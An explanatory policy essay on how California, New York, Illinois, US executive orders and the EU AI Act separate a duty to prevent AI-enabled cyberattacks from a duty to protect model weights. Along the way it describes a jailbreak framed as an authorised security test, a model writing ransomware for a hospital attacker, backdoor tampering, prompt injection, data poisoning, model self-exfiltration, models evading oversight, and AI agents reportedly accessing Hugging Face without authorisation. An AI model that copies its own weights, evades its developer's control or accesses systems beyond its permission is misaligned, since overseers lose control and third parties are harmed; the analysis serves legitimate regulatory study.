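# Two cyber duties in frontier AI law: preventing attacks by AI models and protecting the models themselves

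## What are the two cyber duties, and why are they confused?

The European Union and California both regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, and their rules cover two separate cybersecurity duties. The first is to keep a model from attacking other people's computers or helping someone else attack them. The second is to keep people from stealing the model or tampering with it. A developer can do one well and the other badly. Lawyers, companies and sometimes lawmakers use the same words for both ("cyber risk", "cybersecurity", "security"), so a reader can easily mistake a rule about one for a rule about the other.

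Both duties concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour, and the EU's code of practice also calls them "parameters". Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it.

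Most users never handle a model's weights. They send requests to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers and returns only its answers. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of their secure storage by an outsider, an employee or the model itself (self-exfiltration).

Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and they put filters around the hosted versions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what those safeguards are meant to block. For instance, a user might describe a break-in as an authorised security test. The user gets a forbidden answer but no copy of the weights, so a jailbreak is very different from a theft, even though people call both "hacking the AI".

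### The two duties compared

The cyber-offence duty is a legal duty to assess and reduce the risk that a model carries out or enables cyberattacks on others. The model-security duty is a legal duty to protect a model and its infrastructure from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Readers can tell the two duties apart by asking five questions.

| | Cyber-offence duty | Model-security duty |
|---|---|---|
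| Who attacks? | A user of the model, or the model itself when it acts on its own | Foreign spies, criminals, a competitor, a disloyal employee, or a model that copies itself out |
| What does the attacker go after? | Somebody else's computers | The weights, and the servers and accounts around them |
| Who suffers the harm? | Outsiders, who may never have dealt with the developer | The developer first, then anyone hurt by what the thief or saboteur does next |
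| Which controls help? | Tests of hacking ability, refusal training, filters, monitoring of use, account suspensions | Encryption, short access lists, insider-threat checks, isolated environments |
| Which experts can check? | Specialists in offensive hacking who measure what the model can do | Security auditors and penetration testers who try to reach the weights |

The last row causes much of the confusion, because people from the same profession do both kinds of checking. On the offence side, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) catalogues the tests. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.) In a capture-the-flag exercise, an AI agent gets a set of hacking puzzles in an isolated environment. A cyber range is a larger simulated network where the agent must plan an intrusion over many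 steps. In a controlled trial, researchers give some people AI assistance and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how far each group gets.

All of these tests measure what a model can do to a target, and a developer could run every one of them while leaving its weights on an unprotected server. Checking the server is a separate job, though the same staff at a security firm might well do both in the same month. They would give the developer an estimate of what the model could do to someone else's network, and a separate list of vulnerabilities in the developer's own.

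### A hospital and a spy

Suppose a company offers a capable model through its website and keeps the weights encrypted in storage. A criminal opens an account, planning to lock a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. He asks the model to find a flaw in the hospital's remote-login software, write code that exploits it, and disguise the ransomware from antivirus programs. The model complies, and the hospital loses its records.

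The encryption worked, but it did not protect the hospital because the company's own servers unlock the weights to answer customers, and the criminal was a customer. Stricter background checks on the company's engineers would not have helped either. The company might have stopped him with a refusal, a filter on the model's answers, or a monitoring team that noticed the pattern of requests and closed the account.

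Cases of this general kind have already happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, one developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. The review also describes experimental malware that contacts a hosted AI service while it runs to generate code that evades antivirus software. Providers can disrupt such malware by suspending the attacker's account. Some model generations ago, OpenAI similarly argued in a comment to the NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, that hosting its models rather than releasing their weights often made it possible to detect and disrupt abuse. It had worked with Microsoft to do this against state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo.

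Now suppose a foreign intelligence officer bribes one of the company's engineers, who copies the same model's weights to a server abroad. The officer has sent the model no request to refuse and has no account for the company to suspend. The company's filters run on its own servers, so they don't cover the stolen copy.

Refusal training does travel with the weights, since it is part of what the model learned, and it might slow down a careless thief. A competent one can train it away. For the person who holds it, a stolen model is in much the same position as an open-weight one, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international review, notes that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove. The controls that could have protected the company are the ones that were useless to the hospital: fewer people with access to the weights, storage that raises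 an alarm when someone copies a very large file, checks on staff. The spy may have no interest in hacking anybody, either. He may want to build a rival product. (He may also use the copy for attacks, and that possibility is the main reason for thinking that the duties are connected.)

A spy could also alter the weights instead of stealing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this tampering, which means interfering with a system's development so that it behaves differently once in use. One example is planting a backdoor, a trigger that sets off a particular behaviour. It is unclear how serious this threat is. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that an outsider could do so in practice, and some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it. Tampering belongs with theft under the model-security duty, and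 testing a model's hacking skill is a poor way to look for it.

The two duties also differ in how they affect other people. The hospital's own security staff may want to ask the model exactly what the criminal asked, so that they can patch the flaw before he finds it. In the final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, and that skill is as useful for repair as for attack. A developer that makes its model refuse every question about software flaws therefore denies defenders this help too, a dilemma the international review discusses at length. Encrypting the weights takes nothing from the hospital. The cyber-offence duty therefore requires the developer to judge how much legitimate use to give up, while the burden of the model-security duty, in money and inconvenience, falls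 mostly on the developer itself.

### Other things people call cybersecurity

The word has other meanings that have little to do with either duty. One is the use of AI for defence, such as sorting through security alerts or finding and fixing flaws. A government can promote this use without requiring anything of the developer whose model the criminal used or the company that lost its weights.

Another is the developer's ordinary corporate security. Like any other company, an AI company has email, a payroll and a customer database. Stealing its customers' billing details is a data breach, but it doesn't require access to a model. The two kinds of security overlap in practice, since a stolen email password can be the first step towards stealing the weights. But a company could meet a general security standard for its offices and still protect the weights, its most valuable file, badly.

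Another concern is the security of everyday AI products, such as a restaurant's ordering assistant or an insurer's pricing tool. A typical worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a system by planting malicious instructions in what it reads. The restaurant has good reason to care about this, but it has not trained a frontier model and may not hold any model weights.

### Where official bodies have drawn the line

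The UK government explicitly separated the two duties. Its May 2024 consultation, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, covered only cyber security risks to AI. It excluded wider matters such as safety and "the cyber security risks that stem from AI", which other parts of government were working on. That scope includes the spy but not the hospital. The government kept the subjects separate even though it called cyber security an essential precondition for the safety of AI systems.

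The consultation led to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code of 13 principles. It applies to all AI systems intended for deployment, so its audience is much broader than frontier developers. It mentions weights only briefly, requiring developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential. Other provisions call for access controls on models and data, limits on how fast outsiders can query a model (to make reverse-engineering harder), and independent security testers with skills relevant to AI. The government treats the code as an addendum to its code for software vendors and has a separate Cyber Governance Code for every organisation that uses digital technology, so Britain covers corporate security and AI security in different documents. The government planned to submit the AI code to ETSI, a European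 standards body, as the basis for a global standard.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for industry and government, has divided the field differently. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, with three focus areas:

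- Secure: protecting AI systems, their supply chains and the data they rely on.
- Defend: using AI to improve an organisation's cyber defences.
- Thwart: building resilience against attackers who use AI.

Secure covers the theft of weights along with much else, since the draft's examples range from restaurants that forecast demand to power grids that balance loads. Thwart and the cyber-offence duty address different parties, though they are easy to confuse. Thwart is advice for the hospital, which has to prepare for faster and more numerous attacks, while the cyber-offence duty binds the developer whose model the criminal used. None of the three areas, as NIST defines them, centres on a developer measuring and limiting its own model's hacking ability, so a company could follow the whole profile and still not have met the cyber-offence duty.

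Megas and colleagues also wrote that the areas have something in common and that each enables the other two, and NIST's news release showed them as overlapping circles. The drafters have left open whether to present the areas together, and they asked reviewers what value there might be in presenting each one separately.

The profile is unfinished. Public comment closed on January 30, 2026, NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, and its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new title reflects an executive order of September 29, 2026, which MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI", and defined the new term to cover the same technologies.

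People who agree that there are two duties can still disagree about which one a given safeguard belongs to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, limited its account of safeguards to those that prevent harmful cyberattacks and expressly excluded those that protect models from compromise, which is the same division as in the table above. But its examples of excluded safeguards were secure access protocols and jailbreak prevention, and the second is slightly odd. A jailbreak does attack the developer's safeguards. Yet if the criminal had needed one to get his ransomware, the hospital would still have been the victim, the weights would still have been safe in storage, and the remedy would still have been better refusals and filters.

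### The voluntary commitments of 2023

American policy has paired the two duties since at least July 2023, when several AI companies made voluntary promises to the Biden administration. The text of those promises, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists the duties separately. Item 1, under "Safety", commits companies to red-teaming, which means testing a model by playing the adversary. The tests are to cover cyber capabilities, such as the ways a system can help someone discover or exploit vulnerabilities. Item 3, under "Security", commits companies to protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They promised to treat these as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, set up a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023),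 from a second round that September, again included the item on weights.

The wording around the list is less precise. The introduction to the July text uses "cybersecurity" for one of the risks that companies should assess before releasing a product, and "cyber and insider threats" for dangers they should protect their models from. Item 4, also under "Security", calls for bounties or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors". Someone who showed that a model would write ransomware on request could presumably claim one, even though the discovery has nothing to do with protecting the model's weights.

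An accompanying fact sheet went further. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes its claim that red-teaming would guard against "the most significant sources of AI risks, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity". Read literally, this lists the protection of computers as a source of risk. The drafters evidently meant cyberattacks, and the slip is harmless in a press document. But the companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and in a regulation the choice of word can decide what a developer has to do.

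## Where do American laws and orders place each duty?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that covers both duties in separate clauses. The largest developers must write, publish and follow a document explaining how they handle each duty, but none of the three states sets a minimum standard for either. Federal policy is more limited. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on the two subjects separately, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order is mostly about what models can do to other people's computers, and developers' participation is voluntary.

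### California's SB 53, clause by clause

California's governor approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The law works mainly through the frontier AI framework, a document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The table sorts the law's main cyber references, based on the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws.

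| Provision | Subject | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1(j) | The legislature's concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" | Cyber-offence |
| 22757.11(c)(1)(B) | "Cyberattack" in the definition of catastrophic risk | Cyber-offence |
| 22757.12(a)(2)–(3) | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and mitigations | Cyber-offence, along with weapons and loss of control |
| 22757.12(a)(7) | Securing unreleased model weights | Model-security |
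| 22757.12(f) | The developer's own cybersecurity as a reason to redact published documents | Neither, though it mostly shields details of model security |

The law's wording is more careful than the White House's was in 2023. In the chapter that binds frontier developers, "cybersecurity" appears five times, always referring to the protection of the developer or its weights. The law uses "hacking" and "cyberattack" for attacks on other people. Searching the chapter for "cybersecurity" would therefore turn up the duty to protect models but not the duty to prevent attacks by them.

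The finding in section 1(j) is the broadest statement on attacks by AI models. In it the legislature expressed concern about capabilities, such as hacking, that pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions". This covers both the criminal who used a model against the hospital and a model that attacks on its own. None of the findings mentions the theft of model weights. However, findings only explain why a legislature acted and impose no duties on developers.

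The definition of catastrophic risk matters much more, because most of the framework's contents depend on it. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

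- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The item on weapons covers a model that helps a person, but the item on cyberattacks covers only a model that acts more or less alone. The criminal in the hospital case picked the target, asked for each piece of code and presumably launched the ransomware himself, so his attack would fall outside the definition even if the damage passed a billion dollars. California's cyber-offence duty therefore leaves out most of the attacks that a model merely enables, which is a large gap between the legislature's stated worry and the rule it wrote.

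The word "meaningful" leaves some room for argument. In the largely automated intrusion that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described, people still stepped in at the critical points, which sounds like meaningful intervention. A case where a criminal gives an AI agent a list of hospitals to attack and does nothing more until it finishes would fit the definition better. SB 53 does not define "cyberattack" either, so it is unclear, for example, whether an agent that quietly reads a company's files without damaging anything has carried one out.

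The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from information that a model outputs if anyone can find that information in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This exclusion matters for hacking because much information about software flaws is public, since defenders need it. A model that recites a published description of an old flaw adds no catastrophic risk under this definition, but one that finds and exploits a new flaw might.

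The definition applies to the list of subjects that the framework must cover. Item 2 covers the thresholds a developer uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and item 3 covers the mitigations it applies after that assessment. Neither item mentions computers. They cover hacking only because the definition includes cyberattacks, so a developer has to read the two provisions together to see that it needs a threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. Other items address the same risk through the rest of a model's life, including the review of assessments before a developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of internal use.

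Item 7 is the model-security duty. The framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This covers much of what section 1 described, including the bribed engineer, an internal party who transferred the weights, and the spy who plants a backdoor, which is a modification. Item 7 has no capability threshold, so a developer whose model is very poor at hacking must still describe how it protects the weights, at least until it releases them (what counts as "unreleased" is a question of scope).

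The provision on redaction, 22757.12(f), uses "cybersecurity" for the developer's own defences. When a developer publishes its framework, it may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

In practice a developer will probably use the cybersecurity ground for its account of item 7. A list of who can open the weights store, and of which actions set off an alarm, would be very useful to the spy. Results from hacking tests are another matter. If a developer wants to hide the details of an exploit that its model wrote, the people at risk are the users of the flawed software, and the natural ground is public safety or national security. A developer that cited "cybersecurity" to conceal how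 well its model hacks would usually be confusing the duties. (An exception would be a test in which the model attacked the developer's own systems.)

California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, must "strongly consider" risks to a developer's cybersecurity before passing those reports to other agencies. Their annual public reports must also omit anything that would compromise that cybersecurity.

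### A duty to have a plan

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches the listed subjects. The law sets no minimum standard for those approaches. It doesn't specify a score on a hacking test above which a developer must hold a model back, or a list of security controls required wherever model weights are stored.

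Suppose one developer writes in its framework that two employees must approve every copy of its weights and that an outside firm tries to break in twice a year. A rival writes that it protects its weights with passwords and annual staff training. If both do what they wrote, both have addressed item 7. If the first developer then lets a single employee approve copies, it has broken its own framework and therefore the law, while the rival would still be complying with weaker protections. The same could happen with the duty to prevent attacks by models, where one developer might set its threshold at a model that can break into a small business and another at a model that can shut down a power grid.

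The duty still has some force, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare the published plans, and a developer with an embarrassing one has some reason to improve it. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but here too the law requires only a description. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it forbids large developers to make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The legislature wrote in the last of its findings that it intended to create more transparency and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

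California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required a developer to put reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections in place before it started training a covered model. Those protections had to suit the risks, including the risk from sophisticated attackers, so the state could have argued that passwords and staff training were not enough. However, the clause separated the two duties less clearly than its successor does. The protections were meant to prevent unauthorised access and unsafe modification, which belong to model security, but also misuse, which could describe what the hospital's attacker did with an ordinary account.

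### Where California's clauses meet

SB 53 separates the duties by clause, but it does not seal them off from each other. The most important link is the word "storage" in the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Take the foreign officer with the stolen weights. If he only wants to build a rival product, his theft is no catastrophic risk, however valuable the weights were. SB 53 does count intangible property as property, so the weights themselves might well be a billion-dollar loss. But the incident must involve a model doing one of the listed things, and here the model has done nothing. (A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage either.)

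If the officer's copy then attacks a power grid without supervision, the developer's careless storage has contributed to a cyberattack. If that chain of events was foreseeable, the poor security was itself a catastrophic risk, and encrypting the weights was one of the mitigations that item 3 covers. On this reading, encryption always falls under item 7, and it also falls under item 3 when it prevents a future attack.

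The overlap could affect whether outside assessors review a developer's security. Item 5 covers the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and "the effectiveness of mitigations". If weight security counts as a mitigation, the outside assessment would include it. If it falls only under item 7, a developer could have outsiders test its refusals and filters but not how it protects its weights, and still have described everything that item 5 covers.

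SB 53's definition of the framework creates another ambiguity. It defines the framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a developer that wanted to write a short security chapter might argue that it need only describe the security that prevents catastrophes, and can leave out industrial espionage. The argument is weak, because items 2, 3, 5 and 10 all contain the words "catastrophic risk" and item 7 does not. This suggests that the drafters wanted weights protected against every kind of thief.

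A model that copies its own weights to an outside server would also fall under both headings. Item 7 covers the unauthorised transfer if the model counts as an "internal party", a phrase the drafters probably wrote with employees in mind. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades its developer's control, and item 10 covers the risk that a model gets around oversight while the developer is using it internally.

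The reports that accompany each new model cover the two duties unequally. Before or when it deploys a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Weight security has no separate entry, though it could appear under "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework. The public should therefore expect regular information about models' hacking abilities but much less about how well developers protect the models.

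### New York and Illinois

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, unless its entire text was replaced with that of California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to replace much of the text with California's and keep several of the original provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments on March 27, 2026, and enforcement begins on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

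New York copied nearly all of California's provisions on the two cyber duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same cyberattack item in its definition of catastrophic risk (§ 1420(3)), including the condition about human oversight, so it has the same gap for attacks that a person directs. The items on thresholds and mitigations are the same, as is the item on unreleased weights (§ 1421(1)(g)). The provision on redactions (§ 1421(5)) also follows California's.

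The differences between the California and New York laws are small, but a few affect the two duties. A California framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York one "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. A statement that a company follows industry best practice on weight security might be enough in California, but New York's attorney general could reasonably object that it contains no detail. The stricter wording applies to both duties but may have more effect on the duty to prevent attacks by models, because developers may cite their own cybersecurity as a reason to redact the same details of model security that New York now requires.

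New York also gave its officials more freedom than California's in handling incident reports. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Before sharing a report with other agencies, the office "may consider, at its discretion" the risks to a developer's cybersecurity, whereas California's officials must strongly consider those risks. New York's counterpart to California's finding on dangerous capabilities refers to "catastrophic risks" without giving hacking or any other example.

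According to the New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the new office can issue rules as well as enforce the law. The power to issue rules may matter more in the long run. It is unclear how much such rules could add to either duty, but California's framework provisions have no comparable rule-maker. The release also lists assessing the safety risks of models and implementing "cybersecurity to prevent model theft" as separate tasks. That is the right division, although it leaves out tampering, which the statute covers.

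Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which describes the law as modelled in significant part on the other two. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the state Senate passed, contains both clauses in California's words. Section 5 includes "cyberattack" in the definition of catastrophic risk, and Section 10(a)(7) covers the protection of unreleased weights. The final bill evidently keeps the two separate, because LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which summarises the enrolled version, lists "mitigations" and "cybersecurity" as different subjects of the framework.

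Illinois developers have longer to prepare. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm also argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. If so, a definition that leaves out most human-directed hacking now applies well beyond California.

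The annual audit, which neither of the other states requires, gave the law a new reason to address the developer's own cybersecurity. Under the engrossed text, the auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the documents on its premises. The drafters evidently saw that an auditor could help someone steal the model weights.

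### The 2023 federal order

The federal government separated the two duties before any of these states did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to report their training activities and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. A separate item covered the results of red-team tests. Until official testing guidance was ready, those results had to include any tests of a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them.

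These were duties to report, so a company with poor security could in principle have complied by describing it accurately. But the categories were clear, with the answer about weights covering theft of the model and the answer about exploits covering attacks that used it. The distinction was unclear only in the item on red-teaming. Companies had to describe the measures they took in response to their tests, such as mitigations to improve the results and strengthen the model's overall security. Since the passage was about dangerous capabilities, "security" presumably meant that the model would be harder to misuse.

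Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. For more than a year afterwards the federal government had no equivalent scheme for either duty.

### The order of June 2, 2026

The White House returned to the subject after models' hacking ability suddenly improved. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) attributes the new order to advances in AI models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that models could far outpace humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An explainer from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) gives the same reason, describing models that write working exploits and carry out complex operations with minimal human input. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), a law-firm note, cites threats to AI systems as well as "the threats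 posed by AI."

The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the second concern much less space. Its sections serve quite different purposes.

Under the policy in Section 1, the government will help to harden public and private computer systems against external threats and will protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". The weights of an American frontier model are an obvious example of such property, so this is the order's clearest statement of the goal behind the model-security duty. But the later sections don't require developers to secure their weights or direct any agency to help them do it.

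Section 2 deals with the potential victims of attacks, so it serves neither duty. It mostly gives agencies 30 days to act. Defence and civilian agencies must prioritise protecting their own systems. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate patches, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must make it easier for bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. This might help the hospital from section 1 directly, but it requires nothing new of the company whose model attacked it.

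Section 3, titled "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", is mostly about models' hacking ability rather than how to guard the models. Agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process "to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI ..." and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Whether a model is covered depends on how well it can hack, regardless of how securely its weights are stored.

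David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, similarly said the framework should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to incremental new versions of existing ones, according to Federal News Network.

The rest of section 3 describes a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether its model is covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. Sacks wrote that an earlier draft had a 90-day period, and that shortening it would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

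This serves the assessment half of the cyber-offence duty fairly well, because officials with classified knowledge may be able to spot dangerous abilities that a company's own testers miss. Early access for partners is also a kind of mitigation, because the later release does less damage if a bank can use the model to find and patch its flaws before criminals get it. Section 3 has no provision on what the developer should do after that, including refusals, filters and account monitoring, which are the controls that might have stopped the hospital's attacker.

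Section 3 addresses model security in the terms on which developers would give the government access to their models. Those terms would cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks, the protection of intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. The most natural reading is that they bind the government while it has access. This protects models from theft, since a federal employee could leak a model as easily as a company engineer could. But the clause doesn't regulate the developer's own security, and it may have little bearing on model weights if officials only send requests to a hosted model.

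Section 3 does not create a duty in the strict sense either. It expressly bars reading its provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, and a developer that declines to take part does not violate the order.

Section 4 requires the attorney general to give priority to enforcing federal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer. This covers the man who attacked the hospital, but the section doesn't mention the company that sold him access. The priority probably wouldn't cover the bribed engineer either, because he copied the weights without using AI. If a thief used AI agents to break into the developer's servers, section 4 would apply, and it would treat the developer like any other victim of computer crime.

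Readers are likely to confuse the two duties, partly because of the order's wording. "Secure" describes the best technology in section 1 and a staged release in the title of section 3, while "cybersecurity" in the list of access conditions means protecting the developer's model. Still, the duties are easier to tell apart when the order is read section by section than its headings suggest.

### An unpublished framework and a public accord

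The agencies had until August 1, 2026, 60 days in all, to design the voluntary framework, and they apparently met the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finalised the framework and would discuss it with industry the next day. The official gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, added that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start to use it.

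Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text released, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview that big companies received. A day later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the document was still not public. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covers. In his title, Conner calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's language against licensing.

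Because the framework is secret, the public can't tell whether it serves both duties. The order requires it to address hacking ability in some way, since that ability is what makes a model "covered". The agencies may also have set conditions on how developers protect their weights, perhaps in exchange for the government's promise to protect the models it receives, or they may have left weight security out. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an adversary might learn from a published threshold for dangerous hacking what American testers look for. There is less obvious reason to hide whether the framework covers weight security at all.

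The latest federal effort, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is public but even less binding. Several large AI companies signed this voluntary pact on internal controls and audits on September 29, 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarises its four layers: companies monitor their models during training and deployment, internal teams check that the monitoring works, outside auditors assess the controls, and a board committee reviews the results.

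The White House later announced deadlines, after a meeting on December 3. The companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The signers thus promised to stop their own models from breaking into systems, which had become urgent after the AI agents accessed the platform Hugging Face without authorisation in July.

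Baker Botts' summary mentions no promise to protect weights, although the 2023 voluntary commitments had a separate item for it. The summary lists "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" as the areas that companies will monitor. "Cybersecurity" clearly refers to a danger again, because the stated purpose is to ensure that models do not hack.

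## Where do the EU AI Act and its code of practice place each duty?

The EU's AI Act places the two duties in separate points of Article 55, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet them. The code covers the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks mainly under "safety", and theft of the model under "security". It keeps to this division fairly consistently, but the labels can confuse readers because most people would look first under "security" for the rules on hacking.

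### Article 55

Article 55 applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which is roughly the Act's name for frontier models. A systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. The European Union's *Article 55* gives their providers four obligations on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model:

- (a) evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
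- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may stem from the model's development, placing on the market or use;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- (d) ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Points (a) and (b) contain the cyber-offence duty, and point (d) is the model-security duty. As in California's law, the word "cybersecurity" appears only in the clause about protecting the model. Points (a) and (b) don't mention hacking, so a developer has to find out elsewhere whether hacking is a systemic risk.

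*Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists "offensive cyber capabilities" among the risks, such as the ways a model can enable people to discover and exploit vulnerabilities. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that recitals are not strictly binding. Recital 110 therefore could not create a duty by itself, but it is good evidence of what lawmakers meant by the systemic risks in points (a) and (b).

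In point (a), "adversarial testing" means attacking the model's behaviour, for example by trying to get it to write ransomware. A security specialist might take the phrase to mean trying to break into the developer's network, which would instead be a way to check compliance with point (d).

The European duty to prevent attacks by models is broader than the Californian one. Recital 110 has no equivalent of SB 53's condition about human oversight, and helping the criminal who attacked the hospital is the kind of enabling the recital describes. One attack on one hospital may be too small to count as a systemic risk, which must significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. But a model that would give the same help to anyone with an account could well pose such a risk.

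Point (b) of Article 55 covers the "sources" of systemic risks, and recital 110 lists "model security" among the conditions that influence those risks. A European developer that assesses the risk of attacks by its model therefore has to consider whether someone could steal the model, even though point (b) doesn't mention storage, the word that links the two duties in California's law.

### Article 15 is about other products

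The Act also addresses cybersecurity in Article 15, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens university applicants or judges people's creditworthiness, and AI in medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities to alter how they work. For example, a fraudster might plant false records in the data used to train a credit-scoring tool so that it approves his friends' loans. The attacks listed in the article include this one, known as data poisoning, as well as inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidential information.

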